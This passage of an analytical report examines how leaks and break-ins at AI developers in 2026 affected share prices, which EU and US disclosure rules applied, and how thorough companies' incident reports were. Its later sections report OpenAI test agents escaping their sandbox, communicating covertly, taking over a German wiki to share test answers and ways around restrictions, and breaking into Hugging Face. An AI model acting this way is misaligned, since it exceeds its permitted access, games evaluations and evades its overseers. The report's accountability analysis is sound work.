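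Customers have a reason to be sceptical of any such explanation. If false denials harm a company as little as the second experiment suggests, its account of its own motives is weak evidence, and details that customers can check deserve more weight. Anthropic's admission is fairly credible because it matches the public evidence, including the contents of the package.

### How to measure the effect of news on a share

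Financial economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They estimate how the share would probably have moved without the news and subtract this from what it actually did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The return is the percentage change in price, and the market return is usually the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, so a share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from returns before the event, often over several months.

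Suppose that a share falls 6.4% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, and assume that β is 1.2 and α is zero. The expected return is 1.2 × −1.5% = −1.8%, and the abnormal return is:

−6.4% − (−1.8%) = −4.6%

Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement, because some traders hear the news early and others take time to react. They then average the totals over many companies, because a single share may move for unrelated reasons, but these movements tend to cancel out over a large sample.

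If a company publishes poor results on the day it discloses a leak, a share-price study cannot separate the two effects. Such studies also measure what investors expect the company to earn, which depends on fines, repair costs and lost sales as well as on trust.

### Cybersecurity shares after the Mythos draft

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply on Friday, March 27, 2026, the day after Nolan's report, apparently in response to Anthropic's leaked draft about Claude Mythos. According to the Bloomberg figures in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide* (2026), CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5%. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the industry, fell 4.5%.

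Reports differ on how far CrowdStrike's shares fell. Le (2026), in *Anthropic Leak Exposes Claude Mythos*, put the drop at roughly 6.4%. The daily prices in Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026) show a fall from $392.33 to $369.95, or 5.7%. These prices are a better basis for a calculation because they use the same measure each day.

The S&P 500 fell 1.7% that day, and Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) attributed the drop to the war with Iran, which had pushed up the price of oil. Software companies did worse than most. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), a fund of software shares fell 3.6%, and Datadog, which mainly sells tools for monitoring software, fell 7.9%, more than CrowdStrike.

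The abnormal return therefore depends on the comparison. Google Finance's *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc* put the company's β at 1.20 in October 2026, and CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price* put it at 1.07 in the spring. The table assumes that α is zero throughout and that CrowdStrike normally moves one for one with the software fund.

| Comparison | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
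| S&P 500, β of 1.20 | −2.0% | −3.7% |
| S&P 500, β of 1.07 | −1.8% | −3.9% |
| Software fund, β of 1 (assumed) | −3.6% | −2.1% |

The last row may understate the draft's effect, because the draft also described a model that was much better at writing software, which could have frightened investors in other software companies. But the cybersecurity fund's fall exceeded the software fund's by less than one percentage point, so the draft's specific effect on security companies may have been quite small.

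Even an abnormal return of nearly −4% was not unusual for CrowdStrike's shares. Their volatility over the previous 20 trading days works out at a standard deviation of about 2.9% a day, and the usual rule requires a one-day movement of more than roughly two standard deviations, or 5.8%, to rule out chance. This threshold is slightly too strict because the 2.9% includes movements of the whole market, and chance is a less likely explanation when several security companies fall together. Still, according to StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026), CrowdStrike's shares had moved by more than 5% on 13 days in the past year. They had fallen 5.2% on March 24, two days before news of the draft came out. By March 31 they were within 1% of their price before the news.

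The timing and the press coverage suggest that the draft contributed. Investors worried that a model this capable might replace some security products and that attackers might use one like it to overwhelm the rest. Two analysts disagreed with the market's reaction, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026). One argued that a more dangerous model would increase the need for cybersecurity experts.

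Investors who sold because of the draft feared Anthropic's product but didn't distrust the company, and if anything they believed what it had written about its own model. The same shares also fell twice when nothing had leaked. In February, Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for security flaws, and CrowdStrike lost nearly 17% in four days, as reported in Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find vulnerabilities, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* described another large fall. CrowdStrike lost 7% that day. Since official announcements had at least as large an effect as the leaked draft, the leak seems to have mattered mainly because it made the news public earlier.

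The fear did not last. By May 21, CrowdStrike's shares had risen about 46% that month, and the Global X fund was having its best month since it began in 2019, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). Customers had apparently responded to the new threat by spending more on defence, as the analysts expected.

### Share prices after a breach

*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that security companies earned an average abnormal return of 1.36% in the two days after another firm announced a breach. A breach is good news for companies that sell protection, but the Mythos draft revealed a possible competitor to them.

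The breached firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, according to the summary of that study in *Do security breaches matter?*. Other researchers found smaller effects or none. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant loss, even when it analysed different types of breach and firm separately. Across 63 studies covering 20,936 announcements, the average drop is significant, but its size varies with the type of breach, the period, the country and the size of the firm.

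The kind of information lost seems to explain some of this variation. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied breaches that newspapers had reported at US companies. They found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall. But shares fell about 5% when outsiders had gained access to confidential data. Other incidents, such as attacks that only knocked a website offline, had no significant effect.

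When a company loses confidential data, its market value may fall even if customers trust it no less, because investors expect it to pay for notifying the people affected, making repairs and settling lawsuits. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, tried to separate these direct costs from damage to reputation. Across 152 incidents, the average loss of market value was only 0.23%. They found reputational damage at firms that had lost employees' information, but no sign of it at firms that had lost customers' information, where direct costs accounted for the losses.

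That result is surprising, since customers might be expected to care most about their own data. If it holds for AI developers, the salary records that Cathedral reached could have hurt Anthropic's reputation more than the customers' contact details. But the result comes from one fairly small study, and its separation of reputational losses from direct costs depends on how accurately those costs were estimated.

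How a company discloses a breach may also affect its share price. Gatzlaff and McCullough (2010), in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, examined 77 breaches that exposed personal information and found that shares fell further when the firm was less forthcoming about the details. This fits the experiments on silence, but firms may withhold details because a breach was severe, in which case investors are reacting to the severity they suspect.

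*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used a larger and more recent sample of 776 incidents at listed US firms between 2012 and 2022. On average, a firm lost $309 million in market value on the day of the report and $619 million over three days. These averages depend heavily on the largest companies, where $309 million may be a tiny fraction of total value. Shares fell further when the attack was severe or when major outlets such as CNN and the Financial Times covered it.

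Share prices also fell further after a firm's first attack than after later ones, which seems to contradict the idea that repetition makes a failure harder to excuse. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that firms improve their management after the first attack, which restores investors' confidence. Alternatively, later falls may be smaller because investors already trust the firm less and are not surprised by another attack. We cannot tell which explanation is right from share prices alone, because they show changes in investors' expectations, not their level.

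Researchers disagree about how strongly technology companies' shares react to cyberattacks. Tweneboah-Kodua, Atsu and Buchanan (2018), in *Impact of cyberattacks on stock performance*, found that they react less than financial firms' shares, perhaps because investors think technology firms are better equipped to deal with attacks. However, a study cited in *Do security breaches matter?* found that technology firms lose more than others. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber Attacks and Stock Market Activity*, described the market reaction as short-lived but found changes in firms' policies up to five years later, so share prices may recover long before companies have finished dealing with an attack.

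### Source code and private companies

Most of this research concerns personal data, and source code differs from it in ways that matter to investors. A company whose own code leaks usually has no customers to compensate. The harm comes from competitors who learn from the code or attackers who find flaws in it, and may take months to appear, if it ever does. Campbell and colleagues' finding about confidential data therefore does not show that leaked code would have the same effect, even though that code is also confidential.

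This would be hard to test with AI developers because most of them, including Anthropic, had no traded shares when their leaks occurred. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but its share price would be a poor substitute. A 10% loss at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion would have been $38 billion, less than 2% of Amazon's market value, and Amazon would have borne only part of that loss. Amazon's shares fell nearly 4% on March 27, but the rest of the market was also falling that day, so an analyst could not have separated any effect of the leak from other price movements.

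Even if every AI developer's shares were publicly traded, researchers would need many more leaks than are publicly known to measure the average effect on share prices. Suppose that abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, which is reasonable for a large company. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.5%, a researcher would need about 125 independent cases. Detecting a larger fall would take fewer cases, but there is no good reason to expect one from the leak of a client program that customers had already installed.

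## What the law requires developers to disclose

The law often lets a developer keep a source code leak from investors and customers, who then cannot react to it. EU and US disclosure rules mostly depend on an incident's consequences. A company may have to report an incident that exposes personal data, weakens a product's security, matters to shareholders or involves a model causing serious harm. None of the main rules requires a report simply because source code leaked.

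| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident caused by one of the most capable AI models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Not normally |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same, but also names cyberattacks and stolen weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | Not normally |
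| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A national response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and affected users | If the authorities think it necessary |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Not normally |
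| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident that is material to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors | Yes |
| California's breach law | Loss of certain personal data, such as social security numbers | 30 days | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes, for larger breaches |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's emergency office | Only in anonymised summaries |
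| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Probably only in summaries |

### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. The AI Office must keep the reports confidential.

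Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the duty arises when the development or use of the model causes the incident. If a thief copies a company's source code, the model usually plays no part in the theft, so Article 55 does not apply, however valuable the code is.

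The code of practice covers security more directly. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have all signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
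| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code defines the theft of weights to include unauthorised access to a model's "associated assets", but does not define that term. A lawyer might argue that it covers the model's training code, but it is very unlikely to cover a client program such as Claude Code.

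Press reports sometimes attribute the deadlines to the Act itself. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Article 55 requires reports within 15 days, and within two days for the most severe incidents. Both figures appear in the code but not in Article 55. They also appear in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The code is more likely to be Nolan's source, since that article was about a model developer. The mistake matters because the code's five-day deadline is the relevant one for most cyberattacks. It also matters because a developer that has not signed the code has no fixed deadline and must satisfy the Commission that it complies in some other way.

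These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### OpenAI's reports to the European Commission

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in and reported it to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not require reports of future incidents.

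It is less clear whether OpenAI reported an earlier incident. In the spring, its agents took over DSEwiki, a German site for programmers, and used it to exchange test answers and ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers revealed this on September 4. Three days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* describes it as a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident.

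Regnier does not name the incident in the quoted remarks, so Euractiv may have concluded that he meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. But he was discussing the wiki at the time, which makes Reuters' version more likely.

Even if OpenAI reported the wiki incident, the report may have been late. The Commission would not disclose when it arrived, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because the rule forbids undue delay. If OpenAI sent the report only after the researchers had published, it waited months.

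Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used it for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. On that account, there was no serious harm, so OpenAI had nothing to report. But the company makes this judgement first, and the AI Office can question it only if it learns of the incident from another source.

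Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that misbehave during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Yet Recital 115 refers to a model's "development or use", and the code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. The same question would arise if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model.

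The Commission is already using its new powers. In October 2026 its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had requested information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concerned the Hugging Face break-in and three outside organisations whose systems a Claude model had entered. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

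After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer. The AI Office is the stronger forum by Bovens's definition because it can demand an answer and impose a fine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Mandatory reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty applies to makers of software and connected devices available in the EU, even for products released before that date, so it should cover programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's desktop apps.

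The European Union requires a maker to report any flaw in its product that a malicious actor is exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The maker has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the fuller notice. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

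The explanatory notes in the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) describe a severe incident as one that affects how a company develops, produces or maintains its product in a way that could put users at greater risk. Their example is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The notes exempt flaws found through good-faith research.

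Reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users and, if necessary, advise them on how to protect themselves. The national team can inform the public, or order the maker to do so, if this would help contain the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

Companies have to report through ENISA's new platform. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What must be reported*, the platform's 72-hour countdown for the second notice started at launch from when a company submitted its early warning, but the legal deadline runs from when the company became aware of the problem. A company that filed its warning after 20 hours and relied on the countdown could therefore send the second notice 20 hours late.

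### Personal data

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. This includes accidents and access by well-meaning researchers. The company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must keep a record of every breach, even those it does not report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches.

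US companies must follow the GDPR when they handle personal data to serve customers in Europe. The regulation does not generally cover their records about staff in the United States.

Every US state has its own breach law, which usually requires notice in fewer cases. California's covers a person's name combined with items such as a social security number, a driving licence number or medical information, but not a name combined only with a salary. It also covers an email address with its password. California's law generally applies only if someone has acquired the data, whereas New York's also covers unauthorised access. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days to notify residents, with some exceptions, and its attorney general publishes the notices for larger breaches.

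### Investors and materiality

A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to describe a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing, Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

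Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's guidance mentions damage to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as direct costs. The rule could therefore cover stolen source code even if the theft affected no customers. The SEC also treats accidental exposures as possible incidents.

Whether a code leak is material depends on what the code is worth to the business. A listed company that exposed a program like Claude Code could reasonably decide that the leak was not material, since the program is of little use without the model. A leak of the company's main training methods would be much harder to dismiss, because a rival could use them to build a competing model.

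None of this applied to Anthropic during the incidents of 2026, because the duty to file these reports starts once the SEC declares the registration effective. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, it had applied to list its shares on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT", but the shares had no public market yet. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, according to CFO Dive, and Mistral is privately held.

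A company preparing to sell shares has a related duty, because investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out a material fact they needed to avoid being misled. The company might therefore have to disclose a serious theft of code in the prospectus, though possibly months after it happened.

### US laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report under this part of the law until someone was killed or injured. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

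Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. The public can compare a company's later conduct with this framework, but the rule does not require the company to announce a theft.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York amended the law to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so the shorter deadline won't necessarily lead to many more reports of leaks. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find a security failure that the developer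 had not reported.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the takeover of the German wiki. Those laws are even less likely to cover a source code leak.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new undersecretary of commerce for AI security. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. It had not become law by September 7, when Nolan reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

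### Five cases against the rules

Some of the US rules did not apply to any of the five cases below. The SEC's rule did not apply because none of the three companies had listed shares. SB 53 did not apply because nothing public suggests that the incidents caused an injury or a catastrophe, or involved a model deceiving its developer. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

| Case | AI Act and code | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR | State breach laws |
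|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's source, March 2026 | No | Not in force; probably no today | No, on Anthropic's account | No, on Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | No | Not in force; no today | Depends on the files; probably too minor to report | Probably no |
| Mistral's repositories, May 2026 | Probably no; depends on what the attackers took | Not in force; today yes for the infected packages, unclear for the code | Depends on the personal data in the code | Probably no |
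| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Arguable | Not in force; arguable today | Probably a breach; reporting depends on the risk | Depends on the data within reach |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Probably no | In force; probably no | Probably a breach, and reportable if it put people in Europe at risk | Depends on what the salary records contained |

Anthropic blamed a person's mistake for the exposure of Claude Code's source, so its model was not the cause. If a coding agent had made the same mistake on its own, a lawyer could argue that using the model had caused the exposure, but would still have to show serious harm to property. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the question today would be whether the exposure could make the product less able to protect its users. Readable code helps attackers find gaps sooner, but it does not remove any protections. The answer would change if the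 package contained a working key, or if attackers began to exploit a flaw they had found in the code.

**The website files.** The store that held these files was part of Anthropic's website rather than a product it sold. One file title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which is personal data. Whether the GDPR applied to that title probably depends on where the employee worked, and one such detail may not create enough risk to require a report. But the press described only a few of the nearly 3,000 files. The plan for a retreat for European executives may have included names and contact details.

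**Mistral's repositories.** Mistral is a French company, so it must follow the GDPR. Code repositories normally record each contributor's name and email address, so the stolen copies almost certainly contained some personal data. Those details alone may pose little risk, and Mistral said the attackers had not reached the user data it manages. Nobody outside the company has established what else the repositories contained. If they held files closely tied to a model, the code of practice's reference to "associated assets" might also matter, although the worm, not Mistral's model, led to the theft.

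The infected packages that Mistral's customers could download are an easier case because they delivered malicious code through the company's own release channel. A similar attack would now require an early warning within 24 hours. Mistral's code was on sale again on September 17, six days after the reporting duty began. If it was the material from May, Mistral had known about the theft before then and probably had nothing new to report.

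**Hacktron's access to OpenAI.** Under the code of practice, a developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model leads to. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break in and OpenAI's Codex to open the pull request, so Anthropic could have had a duty to report a break-in at its competitor. Both companies could argue that the breach was not serious, because the researchers read nothing sensitive in the repository and reported the flaw within hours.

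The Cyber Resilience Act would be hard to apply too. Its notes exempt flaws found through good-faith research, but there is a separate test for severe incidents, based on what an incident could cause. An attacker with the same access could have proposed malicious changes to OpenAI's products, though someone would have had to approve them. The researchers also controlled a public forum and entered employees' accounts, both of which presumably held personal data. The GDPR would have required OpenAI to report this unless it judged that the people affected faced little risk. The strongest evidence for that judgement would be logs showing that nobody else had used the flaw.

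**Cathedral's access to Anthropic.** This was the only one of the five incidents that happened after the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting requirements took effect. But by Anthropic's account, Cathedral reached business systems and not source code, so the security of Anthropic's products was probably unaffected. The personal data matters more. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed customers' contact and account details, and some of those customers were probably in Europe. The salary records may have included social security or bank account numbers, which could require disclosure under state laws, but the public accounts do not specify this. Anthropic might argue that security researchers are unlikely to misuse what they saw.

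Authorities normally keep GDPR notifications confidential, so Anthropic, OpenAI or Mistral may have filed unpublished reports. The absence of a public notice is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law. This section covers only what the law required each company to do.

### Whether to require reports of lost source code

OpenAI kept the 2023 forum intrusion secret, so no regulator could check its judgement of the intruder. This is a good argument for a wider duty to disclose. If a similar intrusion happened today and involved no significant personal data, the company could probably still keep it secret until its shares were listed.

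Regulators also see only part of the problem, since they depend largely on cases that someone chose to publicise. A duty to report would give them a more complete record, and they could warn other developers if several had lost code through the same supplier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The theft of training code fits that definition, since the harm may come much later, when a rival or a hostile government builds something with it.

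The most practical objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. Small leaks are common, as Wiz's scan for secrets showed. If every misplaced file required a report, officials would have to search for the serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones. The AI Office would struggle to do that. When the European Commission published the code of practice, the experts who had led the drafting of its security chapter warned that the office had few staff and urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Companies might also write vague reports to protect themselves, which would make the record less useful.

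Reporting can also help attackers. An early public notice may reveal a weakness that a company has not yet fixed, and a central store of such reports is an attractive target. These risks are a strong argument against immediate publication, but less so against confidential reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the authorities delay passing on sensitive details. It also requires ENISA to secure the reporting platform and notify the Commission if someone breaches it.

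A third objection is that the public usually loses little when a company's code leaks. The company suffers most of the harm, and it already has good reasons to protect its secrets. Customers can't do much if they learn that a rival has read the code of their coding assistant. When Claude Code's code leaked, a legally required notice would have alerted hardly anyone, because a stranger had announced the leak within ten hours, though the notice might have produced a fuller explanation of the cause.

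This objection is convincing for client programs, but less so for the code that trains and runs the most capable models. The harm would extend beyond the company if someone used that code to build a dangerous model, or if an intruder used it to reach the weights or alter software that millions of people use.

The better option is therefore a narrow, confidential duty to report. Developers of the most capable models would have to tell a regulator within a few days if an outsider gained access to training code, server code or the systems that release their products. They would have to report the loss of client code only if it put users at risk, and tell the public only if people needed to act. Break-ins made in good faith should count too, because a criminal may have used the same route earlier. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's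 liability. Developers would need the same protection under this duty, or they would have a reason to look less hard for intrusions.

Hacktron's access to OpenAI would clearly fall under such a duty, and so would the theft from Mistral if the attackers took what they advertised. But the 2023 intruder at OpenAI took details from staff discussions, not code, so a law that mentioned only source code would not cover the case that best supports it. The duty should therefore also cover confidential descriptions of how a developer builds its models.

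## What published incident reports and outside reviews reveal

Developers sometimes publish far more about an incident than the law requires, and sometimes almost nothing. A thorough report covers the incident's timeline, cause and scope, how the company detected it, what the company changed in response, the underlying evidence, and the findings of an outside reviewer. The evidence and the outside findings let readers check the rest. Without them, outsiders would have trouble noticing errors or omissions, even in a detailed report.

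The table applies this list to four cases, based on what each company made public.

| Point | Anthropic on the Claude Code leak | Mistral on its infected packages | OpenAI on Hacktron | OpenAI on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Only the day | Yes, for the packages | No; Hacktron published one | Yes, from April to July |
| Cause | A manual step, not specified | A developer's device, no further detail | No; Hacktron described it | Technical causes, but not why staff let the tests continue |
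| Scope | No sensitive customer data or credentials | Exact package versions; nothing on stolen code | No; Hacktron described it | Detailed |
| Detection | No | No | Hacktron reported it | Yes, including missed warnings |
| Changes | "Improvements to the automation" | Removal of the packages | A fix, without details | A long list, partly unfinished |
| Evidence | None | File names, fingerprints and addresses that customers can look for | None | Given to the reviewers; the public saw extracts |
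| Outside reviewer | None named | None named | None named | METR and Redwood Research, on limited questions |

Anthropic's account is the least detailed of the three that the companies wrote themselves. Roy Paz, who had suspected that someone took a shortcut, told Fortune that a large company's release process is usually like "a vault requiring several keys to open". Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its safeguards but did not say what they were. In its April quality report, by contrast, it named the checks that had failed.

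Mistral's advisory gave customers much more detail, including the infected versions, commands for finding them, the name of the hidden file and the address of the attackers' server. Customers could use these to check their machines without relying on Mistral's assurances. A changelog shows when the company revised the advisory. The advisory tells customers what to do, but it doesn't explain how the worm got onto the developer's device or what would prevent a similar incident.

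OpenAI left it to Hacktron to explain the July break-in, and news reports such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) attributed the story to the researchers. OpenAI has not commented on the login flaw, so it is unclear whether the company searched its logs for earlier intruders who had used it.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in

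OpenAI was much more open about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store on its own servers. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they used the store to exchange messages.

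OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26. The report describes three times when staff had noticed part of the problem before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No response described |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
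| July 5 | An unauthorised user and altered settings in Artifactory, after heavy use by agents had crashed it | Rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |

Agents were back on the internet by July 8. Incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced it more than a week earlier.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until July 20.

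OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a report with such embarrassing facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the report shows that agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's report did not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, or who had the authority to stop it. The report covered only technical lessons, and OpenAI said the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders most need to know about that response, because a more secure test environment is of limited use if staff see an alarm and do not act. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decisions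 and safety culture.

OpenAI's report also included little raw evidence. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents and contained no code. Hugging Face's own report on the attack was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did quote a short note from May in which one agent asked others for a file. But it left out the more alarming messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Since its staff had already shown those messages, OpenAI can't have considered them too sensitive to publish.

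### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

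OpenAI chose the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the late-May warning and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. One, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement barred the reviewers from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. They therefore did not judge how staff handled any of the three warnings, even though two fell within the dates the review covered. They saw only one transcript from before July 6.

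METR had set out a more ambitious plan for such investigations in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outsiders to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, a developer could remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's own report discussed this and included graphs of how often agents had misbehaved during training, but the reviewers did not check that analysis.

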